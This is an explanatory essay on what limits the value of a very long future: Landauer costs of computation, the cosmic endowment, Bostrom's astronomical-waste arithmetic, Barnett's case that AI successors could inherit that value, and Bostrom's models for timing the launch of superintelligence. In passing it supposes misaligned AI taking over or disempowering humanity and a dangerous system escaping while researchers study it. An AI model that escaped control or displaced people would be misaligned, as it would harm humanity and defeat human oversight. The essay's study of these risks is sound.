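# Time or computation: what limits the value of a very long future

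## Time, speed and total computation as limits on a long future

A civilisation that survives its early dangers could last for billions of years. The people who write about such a future, mostly philosophers and physicists, disagree about whether time, computation or room for any one mind to grow would be the first limit on what it could achieve. The answer affects how much anyone loses by delaying powerful technology, including superintelligent AI, and how much risk is worth taking to get it sooner.

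Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, give the usual reason for measuring a future by its computation, which is that nearly every goal needs resources, and information processing and storage are a reasonable gauge of what those resources can achieve. They offer this as an assumption. It is most natural if minds can run on computers, so that more computation means more thought and experience, and much less natural for someone who mainly values, say, untouched wilderness.

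### Two civilisations with the same store

Two hypothetical civilisations each have a store of 10^44 joules, roughly what the Sun radiates over its lifetime, but one reaches technological maturity a thousand years before the other. They are otherwise identical. Technological maturity is the stage at which a civilisation has nearly every technology that physics allows, so further research adds little capability. Nobody knows whether this stage is attainable. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises Nick Bostrom's conjecture that a civilisation will eventually obtain every capability physics permits, provided research does not stop. Sandberg and colleagues guess that a million years of development should be enough.

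Suppose both civilisations get there, neither uses any of its store beforehand, and neither store leaks. What has the one that arrives later lost?

The civilisation that matures later still has all of its energy, and once it matures it has the same tools as its neighbour. It has lost a thousand years of living with those tools, which matters a great deal to anyone who died in that period of something the other civilisation could cure. To work out whether it has lost anything more, we need to distinguish four quantities.

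Calendar time is the number of years that pass. The rate of technological progress is the capability a civilisation gains per year. It determines when the civilisation reaches technological maturity, and progress then almost stops. Operations per second is the speed at which the civilisation's machines work, and total computation is the number of operations the civilisation performs over its whole existence. Faster progress brings a higher speed sooner, but not necessarily a larger total, because machines that run twice as fast on the same store of energy use it up in half the time.

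### What the store buys

If each operation uses ε joules, a civilisation that uses its store of E joules at a power of P watts performs P/ε operations per second for E/P seconds. The total number of operations is the product of the two, E/ε, which does not depend on P.

Physics sets a minimum ε for one kind of operation, erasing a bit. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and resetting it to 0 removes that entropy. Since total entropy cannot fall, the surroundings must gain at least as much, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

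The coldest surroundings widely available today are the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, at 2.7 K. At that temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 2.7 × 0.693, or about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. At room temperature the minimum is about a hundred times higher. A store of 10^44 joules therefore allows up to about 4 × 10^66 erasures at 2.7 K. Used at 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, the store lasts 32 billion years. At a thousand times that power it lasts 32 million years and allows the same number of erasures. Starting a thousand years later delays either run but doesn't reduce the total.

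This holds if efficiency is constant, but in practice computing faster takes more energy per operation. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains that the Landauer limit strictly applies to an erasure slow enough to stay in equilibrium throughout. Earlier work cited in *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) suggests that a faster erasure takes the Landauer minimum plus extra energy inversely proportional to the time taken, so halving the time doubles the extra energy.

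Heat is also a limit, because a machine of fixed size has to radiate away the power P that it uses. Once its waste heat exceeds the background radiation, its temperature rises as the fourth root of P. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that erasures per second then grow only as P^(3/4), while the total number the store allows falls as P^(-1/4). A thousandfold increase in power therefore cuts the total by a factor of between five and six. Even the slower machine in the example would need a radiating surface well over a sixth of a light-year in radius to stay close to 2.7 K. The later civilisation would complete fewer erasures in total if it hurried, though with its store intact it has no need to.

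The civilisation would need to hurry if something other than the store ended its history. Suppose it can sustain at most R operations per second, matures at date t, and faces an outside deadline at date D. Its total is the smaller of E/ε and R × (D − t). If the store runs out first, a later t doesn't reduce the total. If the deadline comes first, a civilisation that matures a thousand years later loses a thousand years of operations at full speed, which is one part in ten million when the deadline is ten billion years off. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* calls an end date of this kind "exogenous". An endogenous end is one that progress itself brings nearer, for instance because every advanced civilisation discovers a weapon that destroys it. Maturing a thousand years earlier then only makes the civilisation end a thousand years earlier.

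A logically reversible operation keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so it erases nothing and in principle has no minimum energy requirement. A civilisation could perform a great many of these operations for each bit it erased. Sandberg and colleagues point out that it would still have to erase bits to correct errors and reuse memory, so a finite store of energy would continue to limit the total number of operations, though at a higher level.

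### Negentropy and the cosmic endowment

Computation uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's present entropy and the most it could have. Energy is a convenient stand-in for negentropy, but energy never disappears. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one stops when their temperatures are equal, because the negentropy has run out, though all the energy is still there. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that one bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the surroundings and whenever a civilisation uses it.

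They were answering Sandberg and colleagues, who had noticed that kT ln 2 falls as the universe cools and concluded that a patient civilisation should aestivate, storing its energy and doing most of its computing much later. The two papers disagree about whether waiting increases total computation. According to both, waiting a thousand years does not reduce it, so long as the civilisation keeps control of its stored energy.

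A real civilisation would not start out in control of its store of resources. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use, and most of it lies in other galaxies. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* estimates that it contains about 4 × 10^20 stars, each able to power some 10^42 operations per second for a civilisation that surrounds it with solar panels. The second figure is a speed, so the total computation also depends on how long each star is used. Over the billion years that Arbital allows per star, the total for all the stars is around 10^79 operations. Arbital describes these estimates as handwaving, and they are useful mainly for their scale.

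The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much of it humanity could ever reach. A signal sent now will never reach anything beyond a distance called the event horizon. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts this distance at 16.5 billion light-years today, compared with 46.4 billion for the edge of the observable universe. The cube of that ratio is about 0.045, so fewer than 5% of the galaxies now visible are within reach of anything humanity could send. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image, are already beyond the event horizon, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

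More galaxies move out of reach all the time. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years only the Local Group will remain within reach, which is the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies bound to it by gravity. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that a new analysis would be needed if that model were replaced by one without accelerating expansion.

The assumption that resources do not shrink while a civilisation waits is false of the real universe. Galaxies move out of reach as the civilisation matures, and stars burn. The loss from stars is small for a civilisation able to turn matter into energy, because a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime and the rest would still be usable. Delay therefore reduces total computation somewhat, though how much is disputed.

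### Where time and computation come apart

Neither a long future nor a large amount of computation guarantees the other. In Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, a universe that collapses to a single point gives its inhabitants unlimited computation in a finite time. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler 2007) starts from the claim that the total energy of a closed universe is zero. As such a universe shrinks, its gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the positive energy available to life must grow without limit. Light also circles the shrinking universe infinitely many times before the end, so life has infinitely many units of time if each circuit counts as one.

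Few people accept Tipler's theory as cosmology. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts that George Ellis, reviewing Tipler's book, called it a "masterpiece of pseudoscience". Then, in 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Tipler concedes that his theory is false if the acceleration lasts for ever, but he argues that our descendants will halt it by annihilating matter. Even if the theory is false, an infinite number of operations in a finite time remains logically possible.

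The opposite case needs no exotic physics. A machine that follows fixed rules with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states, so if it runs for ever it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. A finite supply of energy is another obstacle to endless computation. The number of erasures over all time is the integral of P/(kT ln 2). Following Barrow and Tipler, *Universe creation on a computer* notes that this number can grow without bound on a finite amount of energy, but only if the temperature keeps falling. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar proposal for making a finite store of energy last for ever.

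### The galaxy brain

Total computation also doesn't determine how many minds share it. Ten billion small minds could use up the same amount as one enormous mind, and a person who hopes to become the enormous one faces a different kind of problem.

An early discussion of that problem took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to remove most human limits. On 11 August 1997, a member signing himself Max M wrote that he planned to build his uploaded mind into the fabric of a galaxy, and wondered where he would keep the backup. Geoff Smith asked whether a galaxy brain could keep up with its competitors if it used half its matter for a copy. Steve Witham (1997) replied in *Re: Galaxy brain problem* that it would not need to use that much, since recovering one lost bit out of m takes only about log2(m) extra check bits (around forty for a trillion). In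 the same thread, Anders Sandberg (1997), who co-wrote the aestivation paper twenty years later, suggested storing memories in unpowered spheres between the stars, and joked that this might be what dark matter is.

Dan Clemmensen (1997) objected that a galaxy brain could not coordinate its own actions in less time than light needs to cross the galaxy twice, which he put on the order of 100,000 years. He would instead pull his matter closer together, but saw a trade-off between speed and size, since moving matter in faster burns more of it as propellant and leaves a smaller brain. Hara Ra (1997) proposed packing the whole galaxy into a shell a few tens of light-years across around a black hole, to make signalling about ten thousand times faster, but admitted not knowing the numbers.

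A related thread discussed boredom. In *Re: Galaxy brain death*, Sandberg (1997) quotes Max M's worry that a mind running a million times faster than a human one might eventually find nothing left to experience. A galaxy brain, a single mind built from the resources of a galaxy, is still one extreme in the debate.

### Three positions

Those who take total computation as the limit, as Nick Bostrom did in 2003, hold that a delay of years or even millennia wastes very little of the computation available, and that the main danger is losing all of it. Those who take time as the limit are thinking of people alive now, who would gain nothing from technological maturity if it came after their deaths. Those who take the size of one mind as the limit hold that, past a certain point, more years and matter can add minds or repeat old experiences but can't make any single life larger.

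## The case that total computation is the limit and delay is cheap

Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this case in a short 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". He argued from the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live. He concluded that someone who holds this view should put safety first and give speed very little weight, even though the paper opens with an estimate of how many more lives the universe could be supporting now, which is so large that any delay in settling space looks like a disaster.

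### Counting the lives

Bostrom counted only the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he estimated at 10^13. He used an existing estimate that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by a single star, could perform 10^42 operations per second. One such computer for every star would give a total of 10^55 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, and Bostrom thought that simulating enough of an environment for a mind to have ordinary human experiences would not add much to that. Dividing 10^55 by 10^17 gives 10^38 minds running at once.

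If a life lasts about a century, 10^38 minds running for a century live 10^38 lives. Each century of delay therefore loses about 10^38 lives, or roughly 3 × 10^28 per second.

The number of minds running at once is easy to confuse with the number of lives lost per second. In an older version of the EA Forum's entry on the subject, editors Pablo and Leo combine the same three numbers and get 10^28 lives every second. Their calculation as written actually comes to 10^38, but 10^28 happens to be about right for the lives lost in one second.

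Someone who doubts that a computer could have experiences can count biological people instead. Bostrom supposed that about 10^10 of them could live around an average star, which gives 10^23 in the supercluster and about 3 × 10^13 lives lost per second of delay. By Arbital's estimate, the cosmic endowment includes about 40 million times as many stars, so both the digital and biological calculations leave out most of what is within reach.

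Delay loses these lives only if the resources disappear while nobody uses them. The entry *Astronomical waste* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, says that each year humanity irrecoverably loses enough energy to have powered a civilisation like ours for many billions of years. This is an understatement, because the Sun alone gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts and humanity uses about 2 × 10^13, so one year of the Sun's output would run present-day civilisation for around twenty trillion years. But a civilisation that could turn matter into energy would lose little by waiting, because starlight carries away so little of a star's mass. Bostrom's figure makes most sense as an estimate of what a civilisation that lives on starlight would lose by starting a century late.

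### How much delay a percentage point of risk is worth

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Bostrom argued for putting safety first because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

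If the supercluster remains usable for a billion years, or 10 million centuries, and supports 10^38 lives per century, the whole future contains 10^45 lives. Raising the chance of getting that future by one percentage point adds 10^43 lives in expectation. Each century of delay loses 10^38 lives, so a delay would have to last 10^5 centuries, or 10 million years, to lose as many. If the supercluster stays usable for ten billion years, the delay would have to last 100 million years.

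This assumes the civilisation is nearly certain to succeed once it gets going. If its chance of success is only 50%, a delay loses half as much expected value, because half the time there would be no future to postpone. Raising that chance by one percentage point is then worth a delay of 20 million years.

The number of lives cancels out of this calculation. With 10^23 biological people in place of 10^38 digital minds, the break-even delay is still 10 million years, because the value gained from safety and the value lost to delay shrink in the same proportion. The enormous numbers that made the paper famous therefore don't affect the choice between speed and safety, though they do matter when comparing either with an ordinary good deed, such as curing a disease this decade.

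Bostrom also wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", arguing that even the slightest effect on the chance of success outweighs an effect on its timing. Taken literally, this is too strong. In a future of a billion years, arriving a day sooner is worth as much as lowering the risk by about 3 in a trillion. By Bostrom's own arithmetic, an engineer who could bring technological maturity forward by a day but do nothing about risk would still be doing something worthwhile. His conclusion also requires that people can change the odds by more than they can change the date, when both are measured in the same units. This seems plausible for humanity as a whole. A decade's delay loses one part in 100 million of such a future, and it would be surprising if a decade of serious work on safety could improve the odds by so little.

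Pablo and Leo note that writers who mention astronomical waste usually mean the value lost by never expanding at all, for instance because an asteroid kills everyone. Bostrom originally used the term for the value lost by expanding late, which he thought was the smaller problem.

In *Astronomical waste* (2013), a blog post that reuses Bostrom's title, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put an upper bound on the yearly loss from delay. As Pablo and Leo report the argument, the cosmos is about 10 billion years old, so we shouldn't expect cosmological processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of the attainable value each year. A decade's delay then loses perhaps a billionth. Pablo and Leo compare this with a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade, which loses a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much.

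One might reason the same way about a leaking tank. If it has leaked for ten years and still holds plenty of water, it probably won't run dry next week. If the universe had lost a millionth of its usable resources every year since it began, essentially nothing would remain. The inference is weaker for a process that started late or is speeding up, as the expansion of the universe is. Pablo and Leo say that the observed expansion and the burning of the stars seem to fit the estimate of one part in 10 billion, but they give no figures, so it is best to treat the estimate as a sensible first guess.

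### A simple model of when to wait

A simple model turns these comparisons into a general rule. It is a sketch for illustration, and its weaknesses matter later.

Let T be the length of the delay in years and p(T) the chance that civilisation succeeds if it waits that long. Let S be the value of success with no delay. The loss rate, λ, is the fraction of the cosmic endowment that becomes unusable in each year of delay. The expected value of waiting T years is then

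V(T) = p(T) × S × e^(−λT).

Taking logarithms gives ln V = ln p(T) + ln S − λT. Differentiating with respect to T gives

V'/V = p'/p − λ,

where p' is the amount by which one more year of waiting raises the chance of success. Waiting pays while p'/p is greater than λ, and the best moment to stop is when the two are equal. S disappears, just as the number of lives did.

At Christiano's rate, λ is 10^-10. A civilisation with a 90% chance of success gains from waiting another year if the wait raises that chance by more than about one in 11 billion.

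To see how long a wait this could justify, suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of success is 80% today and would climb towards 90% as safety research matures, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of e every 50 years, so that p(T) = 0.9 − 0.1e^(−T/50). With λ at 10^-10, the best wait is about 850 years. Nearly all the benefit comes in the first 200 years, which raise the chance of success to 89.8%. Waiting the remaining centuries is worthwhile only because the whole 850 years loses less than a ten-millionth of the endowment.

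The best wait depends little on λ. If the loss rate were ten times higher, the best wait in this example would fall by only about 115 years. Not waiting at all would be best only if the loss rate reached a quarter of one per cent per year, 25 million times Christiano's figure. Changing p(T) has a much larger effect. If safety research would never improve the odds, the best wait is zero even with a tiny λ. Astronomers can in principle measure λ, but nobody has comparable evidence about p(T), so the claim that delay loses little is much better supported than the claim that delay is worthwhile.

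### What the argument takes for granted

The argument first assumes that well-being counts the same whenever it occurs. Many economic models instead give less weight to later well-being simply because it is later. If the weight falls at a rate δ per year, waiting is worthwhile only while p'/p is greater than λ + δ. With δ at 1%, this threshold is 100 million times higher than with λ alone, and in the example above nobody should wait even a day. At that rate, a happy life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of the same life today. Few people who think about the very long term accept this, and Forethought calls a case for faster progress that depends on such discounting "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". The chance that the future never happens is a separate reason to discount it, which p(T) already takes into account.

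The argument also assumes that value adds up across lives, so that twice as many equally good lives are twice as good, and that those lives are good on the whole. One reason to doubt the second assumption is that people thrive in fairly specific conditions, and powerful technologies change those conditions in ways nobody foresees. Uncertainty about how good future lives will be doesn't alter the rule, because S cancels whatever its size. But if the expected value of S were zero or negative, the total view would give no reason to protect the future.

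The civilisation also has to survive the wait. In the model, p(T) accounts for everything that could go wrong in the meantime, including disasters unrelated to the delayed technology. If these lower the chance of success faster than safety work raises it, p' is negative and waiting is a mistake, however small λ is.

The most doubtful assumption is that delay reduces risk. That depends on what people delay. If everything slows down together, so that safety research, dangerous inventions and political institutions all arrive a year late, humanity meets the same dangers with the same preparation a year later, and p' is roughly zero. Christiano has argued similarly that, because humanity itself creates most of the dangers that could permanently change its prospects, faster progress in general brings those dangers forward at nearly the same rate as the means of coping with them. He suggests that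 replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the next hundred years much more pleasant, and that afterwards the same things would have happened a century early.

He concludes that the relative speed of different kinds of progress matters more than the overall speed. A delay can improve the odds only if some things continue while others wait. Holding back a dangerous technology while research on controlling it continues would meet this condition, but a general recession probably wouldn't. The EA Forum's entry *Speeding up development* leaves open whether faster growth raises or lowers existential risk, and adds that this effect could matter more than all the other effects of the growth.

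In some cases, a uniform delay does not reduce the value of the future as a whole. If civilisation ends on a fixed date, a year's delay replaces a year at the final, much higher quality of life with one at today's, which is the loss Bostrom counted. If progress itself causes the end, Forethought's analysis implies that a year's delay adds a year like the present one and takes nothing away later. Someone who expects civilisation to end this way has more reason than Bostrom had to think delay does little harm, though a uniform delay would not prevent the end.

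### Futures that are neither lost nor ideal

The model treats every success as equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) challenges that picture, and with it Bostrom's advice to care about nothing except existential risk. Bostrom has also stated the advice as a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which tells altruists to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The paper splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. With the subscript b for a baseline in which someone wastes their time or money, and x for the action under consideration, the gain in expected value is

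(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving future better. In one of the paper's examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times because it is more authoritarian and less diverse. The first term is a gain of 1% of K_b and the second a loss of 5%, so the world would be 4% worse off in expectation. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the world government.

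The same point applies to waiting. If delay changes the quality of the future as well as the odds of having one, S becomes S(T), and the rule becomes p'/p + S'/S > λ. A pause in AI development might raise S by giving people time to think before they settle on institutions they can't undo. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists international agreements that would change the timing of artificial general intelligence among the actions that could help. But a pause might lower S if the government enforcing it never gave up its emergency powers. At Christiano's rate, a 1% change in S matters as much as 100 million years of delay. The criticism therefore weakens Maxipok but not the claim that delay loses little of the future's value.

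Bostrom could have defended his view by arguing that any sufficiently good civilisation would, over time, approach the best possible path. If so, the futures that avoid catastrophe would all be worth about the same. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator with secure control of the world. He might discover what is truly valuable and not care, or he might decide never to find out, in case the discovery changed what he wanted. I find it hard to see why every such dictator would end up near the best outcome, and the paper calls this very implausible.

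### If AIs inherit the future

In 2025 Matthew Barnett accepted Bostrom's arithmetic but objected to how people apply it to AI. By his account, they usually argue that the total view favours delaying AI because, as Bostrom claimed, lowering existential risk matters far more than arriving sooner. They add that advanced AI might drive humanity extinct or permanently disempower it, and that a delay would leave more time for safety research and regulation.

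Barnett thinks this conflates two kinds of disaster. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to use the cosmic endowment. AIs that killed or displaced humanity could still settle other galaxies and fill them with valuable lives of their own. The total view gives no extra weight to a life for being human. If the AIs' lives went as well as human lives would have gone, human extinction would not waste the endowment.

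He accepts that extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time, and that someone could build a consistent utilitarian case for delay. But he objects that the usual case leaves out the premise it needs, that a future run by AIs would be worth less, and relies on an unstated preference for the human species. He compares replacement by AIs with the replacement of one generation by the next, in which everyone alive also eventually dies and others carry on.

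*Beyond Existential Risk* likewise distinguishes human extinction from the loss of the future's value. It points out that a misaligned AI could create a nearly worthless future and still keep some humans alive, much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

The earlier model can show how much depends on the missing premise. Suppose that every failure is a takeover by AIs, and let q be the expected value of the future they would build, as a fraction of the value of success. The expected value of waiting becomes [p + (1 − p)q] × S × e^(−λT), and waiting pays while

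p'(1 − q) / [p + (1 − p)q] > λ.

This reduces to the original rule when q is zero. If q is one, the left side is zero, so waiting is never worthwhile, as Barnett argues.

But q would have to be extremely close to one. Suppose the chance of success is 90% and a year's delay raises it by a tenth of a percentage point. If a future run by AIs would be worth 99% as much as success, the left side is about 10^-5, still a hundred thousand times Christiano's loss rate. On the total view, delay is then worthwhile unless the AIs' future has a higher expected value than one under human control, or falls short of it by less than about one part in ten million.

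If q were instead 1.01, the total view would favour the AIs by about the same margin, and delaying to keep humans in control would be a mistake. So the argument for delay depends on whether q is above or below one, which Barnett thinks nobody has shown.

### What the replies need to establish

One commenter replied that Barnett had given no evidence for treating human and AI civilisations as comparable, and that AIs might have no moral value at all. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetric, since an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than a human one, and that we should therefore suspend judgement.

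That answer is weaker than it looks, because comparing expected values requires the average of q, and not knowing which future is better doesn't make that average one. If there is a 20% chance that the AIs would feel nothing and their future would be worthless, then q averages one only if their future is worth, on average, 1.25 times the human one in the remaining cases. That is possible, but it needs a separate argument.

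People who rely on Bostrom's larger figure can't dismiss the welfare of AIs merely because AIs run on computers, since the 10^38 lives in that figure are also minds running on computers. They could still argue that simulated humans would have experiences but AIs of a different design would not. Barnett notes that many effective altruists accept functionalism, the theory that consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than on what it is made of. He also says he has seen very few articles that argue for delay on the grounds that AIs will lack consciousness.

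The commenter also asked what counts as a preference, and whether a thermostat or a plant that grows towards the light has any. Barnett replied that economic pressure will produce AIs with far more complex preferences than either, and that the usual arguments about AI risk assume that AIs will have goals. If they turned out to have none, there would be less to value in an AI civilisation but also less reason to fear a takeover. The commenter was still unsure whether behaving like an agent is enough to have preferences that matter morally. An AI might pursue its goals well enough to defeat humanity and still have no experiences. A future full of such AIs would be worth nothing to someone who thinks well-being consists of good experiences, but Barnett could still value it because he thinks satisfied preferences matter in themselves.

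A second reply is about what the AIs would want. Another participant argued that people care about many things, that no one can list them all, and that people themselves are the only reliable guide to them. On this view, later generations will share most of these values through common genes and culture, while AIs probably won't. Barnett objected that the AIs would not be arbitrary, because people would have trained them on human data. He also asked whose values were meant, since a standard based on human values assumes the priority of humans, which he was questioning.

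On the total view, Barnett is right that a future isn't worse merely because it falls short of human wishes. Supporters of delay have to show that AIs would produce less well-being, which they can do if AIs with goals unrelated to anyone's welfare would spend most of the endowment on things that benefit nobody. But humans might do that too. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the hopeful argument that very rich people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. It replies that some selfish wants never run out, such as the wish to own more than everyone else, and that people with mistaken moral aims may build endless temples to a favoured god. The more wasteful a human future is likely to be, the smaller the advantage that supporters of delay can claim for it. Barnett says he has seen few if any rigorous attempts to estimate what goals future AIs will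 have, and without one, q is hard to estimate.

Some participants said that they value the continuation of human civilisation for its own sake, or that people alive now owe their descendants something they have no right to hand over to AIs. Barnett accepts that people may hold such views. These views can justify delay even if q is one, but they are additions to the total view, so anyone who relies on them has conceded Barnett's narrower claim.

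Barnett's argument therefore requires that AI takeover leave behind a civilisation that expands, and that its lives contain, on average, at least as much well-being as those in the human alternative. The case for delay from the total view requires only that the AI future be worth slightly less in expectation and that delay make takeover less likely. If the two futures were equally valuable, delay would matter mainly for people alive today, who could die in a takeover or while waiting for the medicine that advanced AI might bring.

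## The case that time is the limit for people alive now

Bostrom's 2003 paper also addresses readers who reject the total view. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or will exist anyway. A century of delay prevents 10^38 lives, but on this view that is no loss, because the people who would have lived them never exist. Delay can still harm people alive now, because they benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

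In his 2003 paper, Bostrom first supposed that no one then alive would live to see the far future. Extinction would then take about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it wouldn't outweigh every other concern. However, he thought it rash to put the chance of a breakthrough against ageing in their lifetimes below 1%, and anyone who survived until then might live for billions of subjective years. They could miss this enormous benefit by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age first. On the person-affecting view, people therefore have to balance safety against speed, and Bostrom did not say where the balance lies.

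### Launching now or never

More than twenty years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) quantified it. The paper compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without surgery, a patient with severe heart disease has a small risk of dying on any given day. The risk of dying during the operation is much larger, but a patient who survives it could live for many years.

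His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, new medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the risk of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

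(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of success must exceed 40/1,400, or 2.9%. People could therefore accept a risk of failure of up to 97.1% and still expect to live longer.

The highest acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of the two lifespans, so the 97% limit comes almost entirely from the assumption of 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If medicine reached only one person in ten, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. The model also treats death as the worst outcome. If failure instead meant 1,400 years that were as bad as the successful ones would be good, the limit would be about 49%. However, a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, and Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could then be higher than 97%.

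### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In the second model, safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, and people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. Let R(T) be the risk of catastrophe at a launch T years from now, m₀ the annual death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a success. Expected remaining life is

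E(T) = (1 − e^(−m₀T))/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × (1 − R(T))/m₁.

The first term is the number of years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of still being alive at launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. If R falls at a continuous rate r, waiting is better than launching until R has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom sets m₀, the annual death rate before launch, at 2.5%. Launching today would then give a life expectancy of 700 years. The best delay is 9.4 years, which raises life expectancy to about 910 years and lowers the launch risk to 18.6%. Waiting 30 years would cut the launch risk to 2%, but life expectancy would fall to about 670 years because, on these assumptions, more than half the people alive today would die before the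 launch.

Slower safety progress doesn't always mean a longer wait. Starting from the same 50% risk, the best delay is 1.7 years if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year and 3.9 years if it removes half. But if it removes only 1% a year, people should launch at once, because too many would die while the risk barely moved. Long delays appear when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. With an 80% risk that falls by 1% a year, for instance, the best delay is 14.3 years. (The paper's table prints 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% as well, but its own formula gives about 31.)

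Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that every year of life counts equally. The table below gives the best delay when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount later years at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
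| Life after success is twice as good | no delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of distant centuries far more than that of the next few decades. It affects the choice between launching now and never launching much more than the table shows. At 3% a year, 40 expected years have a discounted value of about 18 years and 1,400 have a value of about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Someone who discounts at that rate and faces a 50% risk that research can't reduce should never launch, unless life afterwards would be better as well as longer.

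A better life after success favours launching earlier, but the effect is limited. With 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%. Above that level, the safety gained from another year of research outweighs the losses from death and discounting. If the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

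The last row reflects a common reluctance to gamble with one's life. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom draws on studies in health economics and assumes that the value of a life grows as its length to the power 0.74, so a life twice as long is about 1.67 times as valuable. A person with these preferences would want at least a 60% chance of winning the gamble. Even with this caution, if the initial risk is 50%, the best delay is 8.4 years and the launch still carries a risk of more than one in five.

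### Fast development and a short pause

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so a more realistic model has two stages. In the first, developers work towards a system capable enough to launch. In the second, they have the system and can pause before deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work, and to slow down again as they run out of easier problems.

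In one of his scenarios, the first stage lasts five years, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The annual rate then jumps to 70% for about three and a half months, drops to 25% for a year and to 10% for five years, and stays at 2% after that. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the risk would be about 12% when the system was ready. The best pause would then be 3.6 months, which would lower the risk to about 8%. If the risk today were 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would be about 15%.

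In the 20% case, someone who could also control the first stage would skip all five years of it and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come four years earlier, at a risk of about 10% instead of 8%. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom assumes rather than measures. Rushing through the first stage would be much less attractive if most of the useful research needed years of theory, or if a dangerous system could escape while researchers were studying it. The advice also depends on developers actually pausing. Bostrom observes that a leading developer could use its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, but that these leads are currently a few months long.

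He also models safety tests that a system is more likely to fail the more dangerous it is. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, with no fixed launch date. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly, because good results make it worth ending the pause early. Testing raises expected value in both scenarios.

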